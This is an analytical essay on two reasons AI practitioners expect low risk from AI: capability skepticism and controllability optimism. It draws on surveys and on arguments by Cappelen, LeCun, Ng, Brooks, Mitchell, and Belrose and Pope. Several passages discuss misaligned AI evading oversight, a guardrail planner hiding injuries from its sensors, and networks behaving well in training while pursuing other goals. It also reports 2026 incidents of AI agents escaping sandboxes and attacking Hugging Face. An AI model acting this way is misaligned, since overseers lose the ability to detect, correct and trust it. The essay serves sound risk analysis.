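# Capability Skepticism and Controllability Optimism: Two Reasons AI Practitioners Expect Low Risk from AI

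## Two separate reasons for a low risk estimate

Capability skepticism and controllability optimism are two views that lead artificial intelligence (AI) practitioners, meaning people who research or build machine-learning systems in universities or industry, to expect little danger from AI. Capability skepticism is the view that AI able to threaten humanity will not arrive soon, or at all. Controllability optimism is the view that such AI would stay under human control or do what people want, however soon it arrived. A practitioner may hold either view, both, or some mixture they have never been asked to explain.

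Much of the public debate about AI risk relies on single probabilities, called "p(doom)", and seldom examines the reasons behind them. These figures differ enormously. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 with two groups of eleven people. The less worried group began with a median estimate of a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilization) by 2100, while the more worried group began with 25%. A gap that large naturally gets attention, but agreement on a low figure also deserves some suspicion, because two people can give the same estimate and share almost none of the beliefs behind it.

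Suppose two practitioners both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%. One is a capability skeptic, who thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone will build dangerous AI by then, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone does. The other is a controllability optimist, who thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will build dangerous AI by then, but only a 1.25% chance of catastrophe if someone does.

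Some vocabulary makes the comparison exact. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which an uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe. The arrival probability is the chance that AI crosses that threshold by a stated date. The conditional risk is the chance of catastrophe through loss of control, given that AI has crossed it. The headline risk, the single figure that a person quotes, is the product:

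headline risk = arrival probability × conditional risk

- The skeptic: 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01
- The optimist: 0.80 × 0.0125 = 0.01

The skeptic gives dangerous AI a forty times lower chance of arriving than the optimist does, but she thinks the risk would be forty times higher if it did arrive, at about 50%. Their overall risk estimates are therefore equal, but the same news about AI progress will change them by very different amounts.

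The formula is correct by the definition of conditional probability, but its second factor is hard to estimate. The skeptic has to judge how a future would go when she thinks it will almost certainly not happen. She may answer 50% because she has considered the question and thinks such systems would be very hard to control, or just as easily because she has no idea.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish estimates based on a lot of evidence from estimates based on little. An expert would report three quantities that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert who reports 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has weighed all the evidence and puts the risk at 25%. One who reports 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 also puts it at 25%, because the ratio of the first two quantities is the same, but knows almost nothing. A headline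 figure of 1% does not show the amount of evidence, which Lohn's proposal reports, or the separate questions behind the estimate, which the product separates.

### What the product leaves out

Headline risk, in this sense, covers only loss of control. It omits cases where AI does what its user asks and the user wants to kill a great many people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI might cause the deaths of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or no one. The product includes the cases where the AI intends it and the unintended cases where a system has escaped human control, but it excludes every case where a person or organization intends it.

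Controllability optimism offers no reassurance about those cases, because a murderous user would want a system that reliably obeys. Capability skepticism is more reassuring, since an AI system that can do little would be of little help to a terrorist.

The product also omits disasters that systems below the danger threshold could contribute to. *Extinction of the human species* lists three proposed pathways from AI to global catastrophe. The first is loss of control. In the second, people use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI contributes to a military escalation. In the third, AI advances fields such as bioscience faster than governments can understand and regulate them. The last two don't require an AI system that could threaten humanity by itself. So the skeptic could consistently put the risk from loss of control at 1% and the total risk from AI at 10%. If an interviewer asks only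 for her p(doom), she might give either number.

### Where the danger threshold lies

Whether someone counts as a skeptic or an optimist depends heavily on where one puts the danger threshold. A natural candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but AI could become dangerous before or after it reaches that level. A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is that AI could pose an existential risk without being AGI, human-level, or superintelligent. A person may also expect AI that does most cognitive work and still doubt that it could overpower humanity, since that might take factories and weapons, or far more strategic skill than a very good office worker has.

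In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, two groups gave similar forecasts of AI capability but very different forecasts of risk. The less worried group's median chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the more worried group's was 88%. Yet by the end of the exercise, their median forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%, respectively. The less worried group contained nine superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) and only two domain experts, so its answers are weak evidence of what practitioners think.

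If the danger threshold sits at that level of cognitive performance, the less worried group looks like extreme controllability optimists. Dividing 0.12% by 90% gives a conditional risk of about 0.13%, or one in 750, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual member believed. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future. The less worried group's median answer was 2450, against 2045 for the others. If the threshold is instead a level of power that would make such displacement possible, the less worried group starts to look like capability skeptics.

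Even that reading is somewhat uncertain. AI might have the power to displace humans long before it did so if people kept it in check, so a late date could reflect confidence in those checks. Some members of the group did give reasons based on capability, arguing that AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the gap between the two dates as still needing explanation.

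A practitioner who says "AGI by 2040, and a risk below 1%" could therefore hold either view. He may think that AGI could defeat humanity but would never try, or would be stopped if it tried. Or he may think that AGI could not defeat humanity at all, which makes him a capability skeptic in the sense that matters here, even though he expects AGI by 2040.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the ground more finely. These three philosophers begin from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

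- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI exists and some of it has destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

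Alignment usually means getting an AI system to have the goals its developers intend. The survival story requires less, since a system that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would satisfy it. Oversight means detecting and stopping harmful behavior, whatever the system's goals.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese. A disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. They estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying four probabilities: that technical plateau fails, that cultural plateau fails given that technical plateau has failed, that alignment fails given that both plateaus have failed, and that oversight fails given that the other three have failed. They compare this to a row of four coins, each tossed only if the one before it came up tails.

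On those terms, someone who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of holding gets a risk of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, while someone who gives each layer 90% gets 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The two estimates of doom differ by a factor of 625, though confidence in each layer differs by less than a factor of two. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% figures too confident, but Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, denies that they have shown this for the alignment layer.

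The words "given that" matter a good deal here, as the optimist from the earlier example illustrates. He can put the conditional risk at 1.25% without being nearly certain that either alignment or oversight will work. If alignment holds 89% of the time, and oversight catches 89% of the cases in which alignment has failed, the chance that both fail is about 1.25%.

But the second 89% has to measure how well oversight works against systems whose goals have already gone wrong, and these might be the systems with the most reason to evade it. Even an accurate estimate of how well monitoring works on well-behaved systems is therefore the wrong input. Cappelen and colleagues note that conflict between AI and humanity creates problems for both layers at once. If oversight caught only half of the misaligned systems, the optimist's conditional risk would rise to about 5.6% and his headline risk to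 about 4.5%.

Technical plateau corresponds to capability skepticism, and alignment and oversight together correspond to controllability optimism. The second match is closer, because Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and their technical plateau requires science to fall short for that whole time, while a skeptic who speaks about 2100 needs only a delay. She could expect dangerous AI in 2150 and still keep her 2% estimate. Many familiar doubts about current methods, such as a shortage of training data, are much better reasons to expect a delay than a permanent barrier, as Cappelen and colleagues also note.

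Their technical plateau is also more demanding because it rules out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity through misuse as well as through loss of control. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues add that if relatively weak AI systems caused human extinction over hundreds of years, this would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems had proved powerful enough to do it. They set the threshold by what AI can bring about, not by a particular level of intelligence.

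### Grounds that fit neither view

Cultural plateau, in which governments ban advanced AI research, corresponds to neither view. Someone who expects a ban will, like the capability skeptic, assign a low probability to advanced AI arriving, but because of politics rather than the difficulty of the science. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would require decision-makers to become convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, and then to keep cooperating even though each could profit by continuing the research. Someone who finds that likely may well regard unbanned AI as a grave threat, whereas the capability skeptic has little reason to expect a ban on something she thinks nobody can build.

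The four layers are not a complete list. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in his commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, many of them misaligned and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives there without a plateau, and without alignment or oversight in any ordinary sense. An estimate that omits such futures counts them as doom, so Dung regards the four-layer method as giving an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and are happy to include a fifth story of this kind, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. A practitioner who relied on rival AI systems to hold each other in check would be optimistic about the outcome, but not necessarily about human control.

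The remaining reason for a low estimate is that killing everyone is hard. Humans are numerous and widely scattered, and RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping them out would not be easy. This is a claim about the victims, and it implies nothing about how fast AI will improve or whether people will be able to control it. In the product, it could be treated as lowering either the arrival probability, by raising the danger threshold, or the conditional risk, by making an uncontrolled system more likely to fail.

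Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the difficulty of killing everyone largely disappears once AI has taken control. An AI in power could have some people make weapons for use against the rest, and it would have plenty of time. The reply has merit, but it assumes that the AI already has control. For an AI that still had to win control, the size and spread of the human population might be a serious obstacle. The difficulty of killing everyone also doesn't protect against lesser disasters. Cappelen and colleagues use the word "catastrophe" for the deaths of millions, and an AI system could cause that without coming close to causing extinction.

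## The case that dangerous AI is not close

Capability skeptics tend to conflate three claims: that AI able to threaten humanity will never exist, that present methods will not produce it and a new idea is needed, and that it will not come soon. The first claim entails the other two, but those two are independent, because a new idea might turn up next year and present methods might succeed after sixty years of slow improvement. Evidence against one claim may therefore not refute another. The first claim directly implies a low estimate of risk, but the other two may not.

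### Never

The claim that dangerous AI will never arrive needs a barrier that no later researcher will get past. One possible barrier is that the idea of superintelligence makes no sense, an argument Cappelen and colleagues set out in their discussion of technical plateau. Intelligence consists of many capacities, such as learning, reasoning, language use and creativity, and these may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have more of. AI might then beat people at any number of separate tasks without being more intelligent overall.

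Intelligence may not allow overall comparisons, but that gives little reason to think AI is safe. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* applies the same reasoning to chimpanzees, which beat humans on some tests of short-term memory. If no overall comparison is possible, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. Cappelen and colleagues add that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

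Anyone who claims that dangerous AI will never arrive has to hold that machines will not reach even a roughly human level. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run a large AI laboratory at MIT and is a scathing critic of AI hype, does not go that far. Brooks (2017) calls AGI possible in principle and says he would not have entered the field otherwise, but allows that humans may not be clever enough to build it. That is probably the most defensible argument for "never". The usual reply, that AI systems will improve themselves once they are about as capable as people, doesn't refute this argument, because people would still have to build the first such system unaided.

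Some skeptics claim only that the kind of machine described in the standard warnings will never exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system that uses up the Earth's resources because its sole aim is to make paperclips. Brooks replies that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argues that human intelligence seems tightly bound up with emotions, desires and common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" that could exist without them.

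The weak point of this objection is that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, as a con artist who understands his victims shows. Mitchell concludes only that it is unclear whether these attributes can be separated, which is a reason to doubt the paperclip story but not to rule it out. The objection also bears on conditional risk, not on the arrival probability.

Only a working system could conclusively refute the claim that dangerous AI will never be built, and that would come too late to be useful. Critics can still test the specific barriers that skeptics propose. If AI systems keep overcoming a skeptic's proposed barriers, that skeptic should be less confident in the next one.

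### Not with present methods

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, gave an early version of this argument in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now", and used machine translation as an example. English-to-Chinese systems had processed nearly all the parallel text in existence, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that humans learn by a very different algorithm.

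Part of that argument is weaker now. Ng was probably right that people learn differently, and language models still train on far more text than any person reads, but the models now translate well. A skeptic therefore has to show that dangerous capability requires learning the way humans do, and not just that machines don't learn that way.

Mitchell comes closer to showing this. She argues that deep neural networks, the many-layered systems behind most recent AI, often learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in their training data that give the right answer for the wrong reason, and then fail when circumstances change. She says they lack common sense, by which she means the basic grasp of space, time, causation and other agents that infants have, together with the ability to abstract and to draw analogies. In 2021 nobody knew how to build these abilities into a machine, and Mitchell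 thought that doing so might involve giving it a body, since much of human thought seems to rest on perception and movement.

The evidence about bodies comes from humans, so it can't settle whether a very different system could do the same work. Mitchell also reported that researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and more data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

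Since then, Mitchell has changed her examples more than her view. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a later essay in The Yale Review, she grants that language models have exceeded human performance on advanced mathematics, but points out that the same systems sometimes fail at elementary-school problems or struggle with a question when someone rewords it. Such failures matter for risk because an attempt to overpower humanity would presumably involve many steps, and an unreliable system might well fail at one of them. But uneven ability isn't the same as low ability, since an AI system that is hopeless at simple puzzles can still be superb at hacking.

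Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that large language models are useful but are not a path to human-level intelligence (quoted in tportal's *Ne brinite, AI nas neće tako skoro zamijeniti, kaže osnivač Google Braina*, a Croatian news report from July 2025). His main reason is that text conveys too little about how the physical world works. He thinks a capable system would have to predict the results of its own actions and use those predictions to plan, and that a model trained to predict words doesn't learn to do this properly.

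LeCun still held this position in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that expectations of AGI were overblown and that it was still years away, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). "Years" is a much weaker claim than "decades", and someone who rejects language models may be quite hopeful about what replaces them. LeCun's lack of worry about what comes afterwards rests on guardrails, which is an argument about control.

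A dangerous system built with present methods would refute the claim, but skeptics and their critics first have to agree on what counts as a present method. In 2021 Mitchell listed transformers (the network design behind today's language models), self-supervised learning and deep reinforcement learning among the new approaches that were causing excitement. Developers have since combined all of them in the same systems. If a skeptic treats each such combination as a new method, no result could prove him wrong. His claim is easier to test if he says in advance what present methods lack, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does. Cappelen and colleagues cite Marcus as a prominent defender of the view that making language models bigger will not give them the ability to plan. Researchers can test each new system for that ability.

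Even if the claim is true, we can infer little from it about when dangerous AI will arrive. Brooks stresses that deep learning took thirty years to succeed and that no one expected it to. He calls its success an isolated event, and says no law determines how often such events happen. This is a good argument against extrapolating smoothly from recent progress to AGI. But if breakthroughs are unpredictable, we also can't be sure that the next one is far away.

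Suppose dangerous AI needs just one more idea, and each year brings a 3% chance that someone finds it. The average wait is then about 33 years, which sounds comfortably remote. Yet the chance that someone finds it within a given period is:

- Within 10 years: 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%
- Within 75 years: 1 − 0.97⁷⁵ ≈ 90%

If AI needs several such ideas in turn, the wait gets longer, and a skeptic who thinks so should say roughly how many.

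### Not soon

The argument that dangerous AI is far off relies more on the ways people misjudge progress than on any one missing ingredient. Brooks lists seven such mistakes, including confusing performance with competence. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume that she also knows roughly how far one can throw a Frisbee and whether one can eat it. The image-labeling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer either question, yet people who saw the caption assumed the systems had that knowledge too.

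Another mistake is to assume that an exponential trend will continue. Brooks found that the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, the 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes. The top iPhone that year held 256, because once a device could hold a whole music collection, customers stopped asking for more. Brooks also argues that equipment in factories and elsewhere takes decades to replace, so even a good AI system would spread slowly.

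Some of his examples are out of date. Current chatbots can answer the Frisbee questions, and his claim that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after one month of classes is plainly no longer true. But the warning behind the Frisbee example still seems sound, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines.

Brooks has acknowledged surprises but kept his general view. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as denying that AI programs are about to replace scientists or eliminate coding as a job. A year later, Brooks (2026) included a section in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* on what had surprised him and what he had missed eight years before. That same month, Hiltzik (2026) quoted him as saying that making a robot seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog is much harder than most people imagine. By the middle of the year, Brooks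 (2026) wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that many things had gone in directions nobody expected.

Mitchell also points to a history of failed predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Mitchell thinks one source of such errors is the belief that every impressive result is a first step toward general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. This history is a good reason to discount confident claims that AGI is imminent, but it doesn't help much in estimating when AGI will arrive, because we would see a long run of premature forecasts whether AGI was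 ten years away or two hundred.

The dates skeptics give also vary too much for "not soon" to count as one position. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what AI agents could do (Fortune, 2025). He doesn't appear to have withdrawn that estimate. It disappointed people who expected AGI within two or three years, but someone who expects AGI around 2035 or 2040 should think it very likely to arrive by 2100. Karpathy's timeline is therefore no reason to expect low risk this century.

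Ng's timeline is much longer. In 2015 he thought it might take hundreds or even thousands of years before some AI turned evil. In February 2026 he said that AI was closer to human intelligence than before but still "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026). The first remark is about AI turning evil and the second is about AI matching human intelligence, so they don't prove that he shortened his timeline, though the second is less reassuring. He was also using a demanding definition of AGI. It requires AI to be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis, and an AI system might become dangerous without meeting it.

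In his predictions for 2026, Marcus says that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. We can soon check this forecast, but if he is right, that will be only weak evidence about 2040. A milestone is more useful for testing longer forecasts. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a machine does several days of real work on a computer with internet tools and passes if it performs as well as a skilled human. The test covers only work done at a computer, so a system might pass it and still fail Ng's own definition of AGI. Even so, a pass in the next few years would be strong evidence against the view that AGI is "many decades" away.

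### A survey about dates and a conclusion about danger

In 2016 two sides argued in public over whether AI is safe if superintelligence is far off. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, was unhappy with the attention that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was getting and with Bostrom's use of surveys of AI researchers, so he ran his own survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the field's main professional association, sent it that March to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long records of achievement in AI. Its one question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them (41%) replied.

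| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In the last two rows combined, 92.5% of the fellows put superintelligence beyond that horizon or ruled it out. He published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

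Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had, and more than half of his respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni counted him among the experts who saw no danger. Bostrom, too, had written that the typical researcher's forecast gave too little weight to late dates.

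Dafoe and Russell also denied that the two surveys disagreed about timing. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had said it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could just as easily have run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed and Dafoe was affiliated with, reported that a longer analysis by the pair found that the two surveys had similar results.

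They then argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, since those also lie more than 25 years ahead. Experts can also be wrong about how remote a development is. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

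The Rutherford story is weak evidence, since one famous failure doesn't show how often confident dismissals fail. The climate comparison is better, but today's emissions cause later warming, and it is less obvious that delaying work on AI safety does any harm. Dafoe and Russell were still right on the main point. The 20 fellows who answered "never" gave a reason to expect no danger, but the 54 who answered "in more than 25 years" did not, since that answer covered people who expected superintelligence in 2045 as well as people who expected it in 2500.

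Etzioni's response, dated November 2, 2016, was conciliatory. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that all three of them wanted claims about AI risk to rest on data and thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the claim that a distant arrival date makes AI safe. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) had already quoted another argument of his, that the popular fear of AI wrongly equates intelligence with autonomy. That argument doesn't depend on when AI arrives, but his survey did not test it.

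### What a late date has to assume

Expecting dangerous AI to be far off supports a low estimate of risk if the period in question is short enough. Someone who expects it in forty years can reasonably put the risk over the next decade close to zero. The estimate can also be low over a century if dangerous AI is expected in hundreds of years, the timeframe Ng mentioned in 2015. But his more recent timeframe of "many decades" could easily end before 2100.

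A skeptic who expects dangerous AI within a century needs a further premise to conclude that the risk is low. Suppose she expects such AI in about forty years and gives it an 80% chance of arriving within a hundred. Suppose she also puts the conditional risk, meaning the risk if it does arrive, at 20% if people had to control it with today's knowledge. The overall risk is then 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%. To get that down to 1%, she has to believe that the conditional risk will fall to 1.25% by the time such AI arrives. This sixteenfold reduction is equivalent to halving the risk every ten years for forty years.

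This might happen, but it is a forecast about safety research and institutions, not about the difficulty of building AI. It also gives her the same conditional risk as the controllability optimist in the earlier example. She differs from him only in thinking control will take decades to achieve.

Brooks states a premise of this kind openly. He accuses pessimists of imagining "Hollywood scenarios", in which one astonishing machine appears in an otherwise unchanged world. He argues that people would meet annoying machines long before belligerent ones, and would adjust the technology and their surroundings along the way. This is plausible if the early machines resemble the later ones. But a skeptic who also thinks that dangerous AI will need entirely new methods should be less sure of it, because decades of experience with language models might not carry over to whatever replaces them.

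The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists typically expected, but still called for safety research to begin at once. It argued that a good outcome would probably require several decades of research and coordination. If so, even a forty-year wait leaves little room for delay.

### Whether safety work can start too early

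The best reply is that nobody can do useful safety work on a machine whose design is unknown. Andrew Ng made this point in 2015 when he said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might become a pressing problem one day, and people might even die of it, but there was nothing productive to do about it yet. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that we haven't even landed on the planet.

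Brooks supports this reply with a story in which someone shows Isaac Newton what an iPhone can do. Newton was a genius, but he lived before anyone understood electricity, so he might suppose that the phone would work forever without recharging, or wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. His safety rules for it would probably be useless. Brooks thinks people who reason about AGI are in a similar position, because nobody knows its limits and so they can credit it with any power they like.

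Our ignorance of how future AI will be designed is a serious objection to spending money on detailed safety schemes decades in advance, but it is a poor argument for a low estimate of risk, because it also prevents us from establishing that the AI will be harmless. And if early work is useless, people will have to do all the useful work in whatever time remains after the design becomes clear, which should make the skeptic more worried about a sudden breakthrough. The main questions are therefore how much notice the designers will have and how long the work will take.

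Some preparation does not depend on the design. Dafoe and Russell describe the underlying problem in general terms, as the deployment of an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives. They note that the mathematician Norbert Wiener stated it clearly in 1960 and that nobody has solved it since. The lack of a solution could be a reason to have started earlier, or a sign that general work achieves little until there are real systems to study.

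Ng no longer says it is too early. He still dismisses fears of extinction, which he called "much more science fiction than science" in September 2026 (NDTV, *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*). But a few weeks later, after OpenAI's agents attacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face, he said there was important engineering work to do on keeping AI systems in check. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he compares AI to aircraft, which engineers can't control perfectly but have made steadily safer by finding and fixing problems. Ng still thinks AGI is many decades away, but this newer argument would apply just as well if it were close.

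## The case that capable AI will stay controllable

The four main arguments for controllability optimism each rely on a different kind of control. Developers might design AI systems so that they can't choose harmful plans, or train them until they have acceptable goals. They might build tools that have no goals of their own. Or institutions might limit what they let AI systems do, whatever the systems are like inside. An objection that refutes one argument may not affect the other three. The design and tool arguments are also incompatible, since the first relies on giving AI systems explicit objectives and the second on their having none.

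### Control by design

Yann LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, though not by way of language models, and the prospect doesn't worry him. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. His technical reason is a design he calls objective-driven AI. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, describes a system that chooses its actions in four steps:

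1. It estimates the current state of the world from its sensors.
2. A "world model" predicts the states that would follow from a possible sequence of actions.
3. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives add a cost for any predicted state that is unsafe.
4. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost.

total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of every state along the way

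The guardrails are immutable and apply at every level of planning. LeCun illustrates planning with a trip from New York to Paris. One step is getting to an airport, which itself involves going down to the street and finding a taxi. A guardrail against injuring people would constrain both the choice of flight and the walk to the taxi.

LeCun contrasts this design with language models, which produce text one word fragment, or token, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time. The formula applies when errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, so it is too pessimistic about models that check and correct their own work. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign would make language models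 controllable. In a World Economic Forum discussion, he also called the current kind of generative AI "not very controllable".

His optimism therefore covers only a different kind of AI that his company, AMI Labs, is still developing. He hopes to start using it next year, at first in industry, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*. If language models become dangerous first, his guardrails won't help. So his low estimate of risk depends on his doubts about language models as well as his confidence in the new design. He has suggested that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, so his estimate doesn't depend on such AI being far off.

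The main objection is that nobody knows how to write the guardrails. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that LeCun doesn't specify them or explain how the module that adjusts the system's costs during operation would work. Suppose a guardrail adds a cost whenever the sensors report an injured person. A plan that hides injuries from the sensors then scores as well as a plan that prevents them. The planner can pick the wrong one without malice because it searches for low-cost plans, and a more capable planner searches more of them. LeCun himself lists learning the cost modules and planning with an inaccurate world model as unsolved problems.

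His reply is that people have long designed objectives, through lawmaking, for humans and for "superhuman entities", by which he presumably means organizations such as corporations. Developers would find the right objectives by trial and error, testing systems in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to isolate a system from the outside world. Digital Watch reports that, like Ng, he compares the result to airplane safety.

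The comparison with law is useful, but laws work partly because courts and police are usually stronger than the offender, and because legislators can close a loophole after someone has used it. Immutable guardrails make loopholes harder to close. Developers could still correct the next version of the system if the first serious failure left them able to do so.

LeCun's confidence in sandboxes was also tested in 2026, when AI agents escaped their test environments. He blamed leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. In Seoul he said that the incidents had exposed flaws in existing safeguards and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, as 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) reports. His diagnosis may be right, but he also plans to solve alignment by trial and error in sandboxes, so leaky sandboxes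 are a problem for that plan too.

### Control by training

Unlike LeCun, the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think people can control AI of roughly the present kind. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), they put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Their main argument is that developers have far more access to an AI system than anyone has to another person. A developer can read and change every weight in a neural network (the numbers that determine what it does) and chooses all of its training data and rewards. An employer can't read an employee's thoughts or adjust their brain, and has to rely on pay, persuasion and the threat of dismissal.

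Training uses this access directly. The developer scores the network's output, and an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats the process a vast number of times. Belrose and Pope compare this to the reward system in the human brain, which also acts directly on the connections between neurons and reliably produces people who care about their families and friends. Developers can do better still, because they can test the same system in thousands of simulated situations without it remembering any of them.

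They also expect AI to learn human values early. Moral judgments appear throughout the text language models train on, and most are simpler than advanced engineering or science. A system should therefore understand and absorb them before it becomes dangerous.

However, even with full access to a large network's billions of weights, nobody can read its goals from them. Training can adjust the weights without that understanding, but the adjustments depend only on the score. Suppose one network behaves well because it has the intended goals, and another because behaving well during training serves some different goal. If they produce the same outputs, they get the same score, so training doesn't directly favor the first.

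Belrose and Pope answer that secret plotting would take up part of the network, which training would repurpose for something that improves performance. This is a reasonable argument against elaborate plots that contribute nothing to the task. It is weaker if the plotting relies mostly on abilities the system needs anyway, such as planning and predicting how people will react, because removing the plotting would then free up little of the network.

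In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most prominent training method, people compare pairs of outputs and training moves the model toward the ones they prefer. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this method will work on much more powerful systems, or that it ensures that a system's goals carry over to new situations. Svarc replies that much of their evidence is old or irrelevant. They cite a spreadsheet of almost 100 alignment failures, but half of the examples predate the method. In another of their sources, a model learned to ask the user at least one question before evaluating a formula, even when it already had all the numbers it needed. The model failed to learn the intended goal, but this failure is very different from wanting to destroy humanity.

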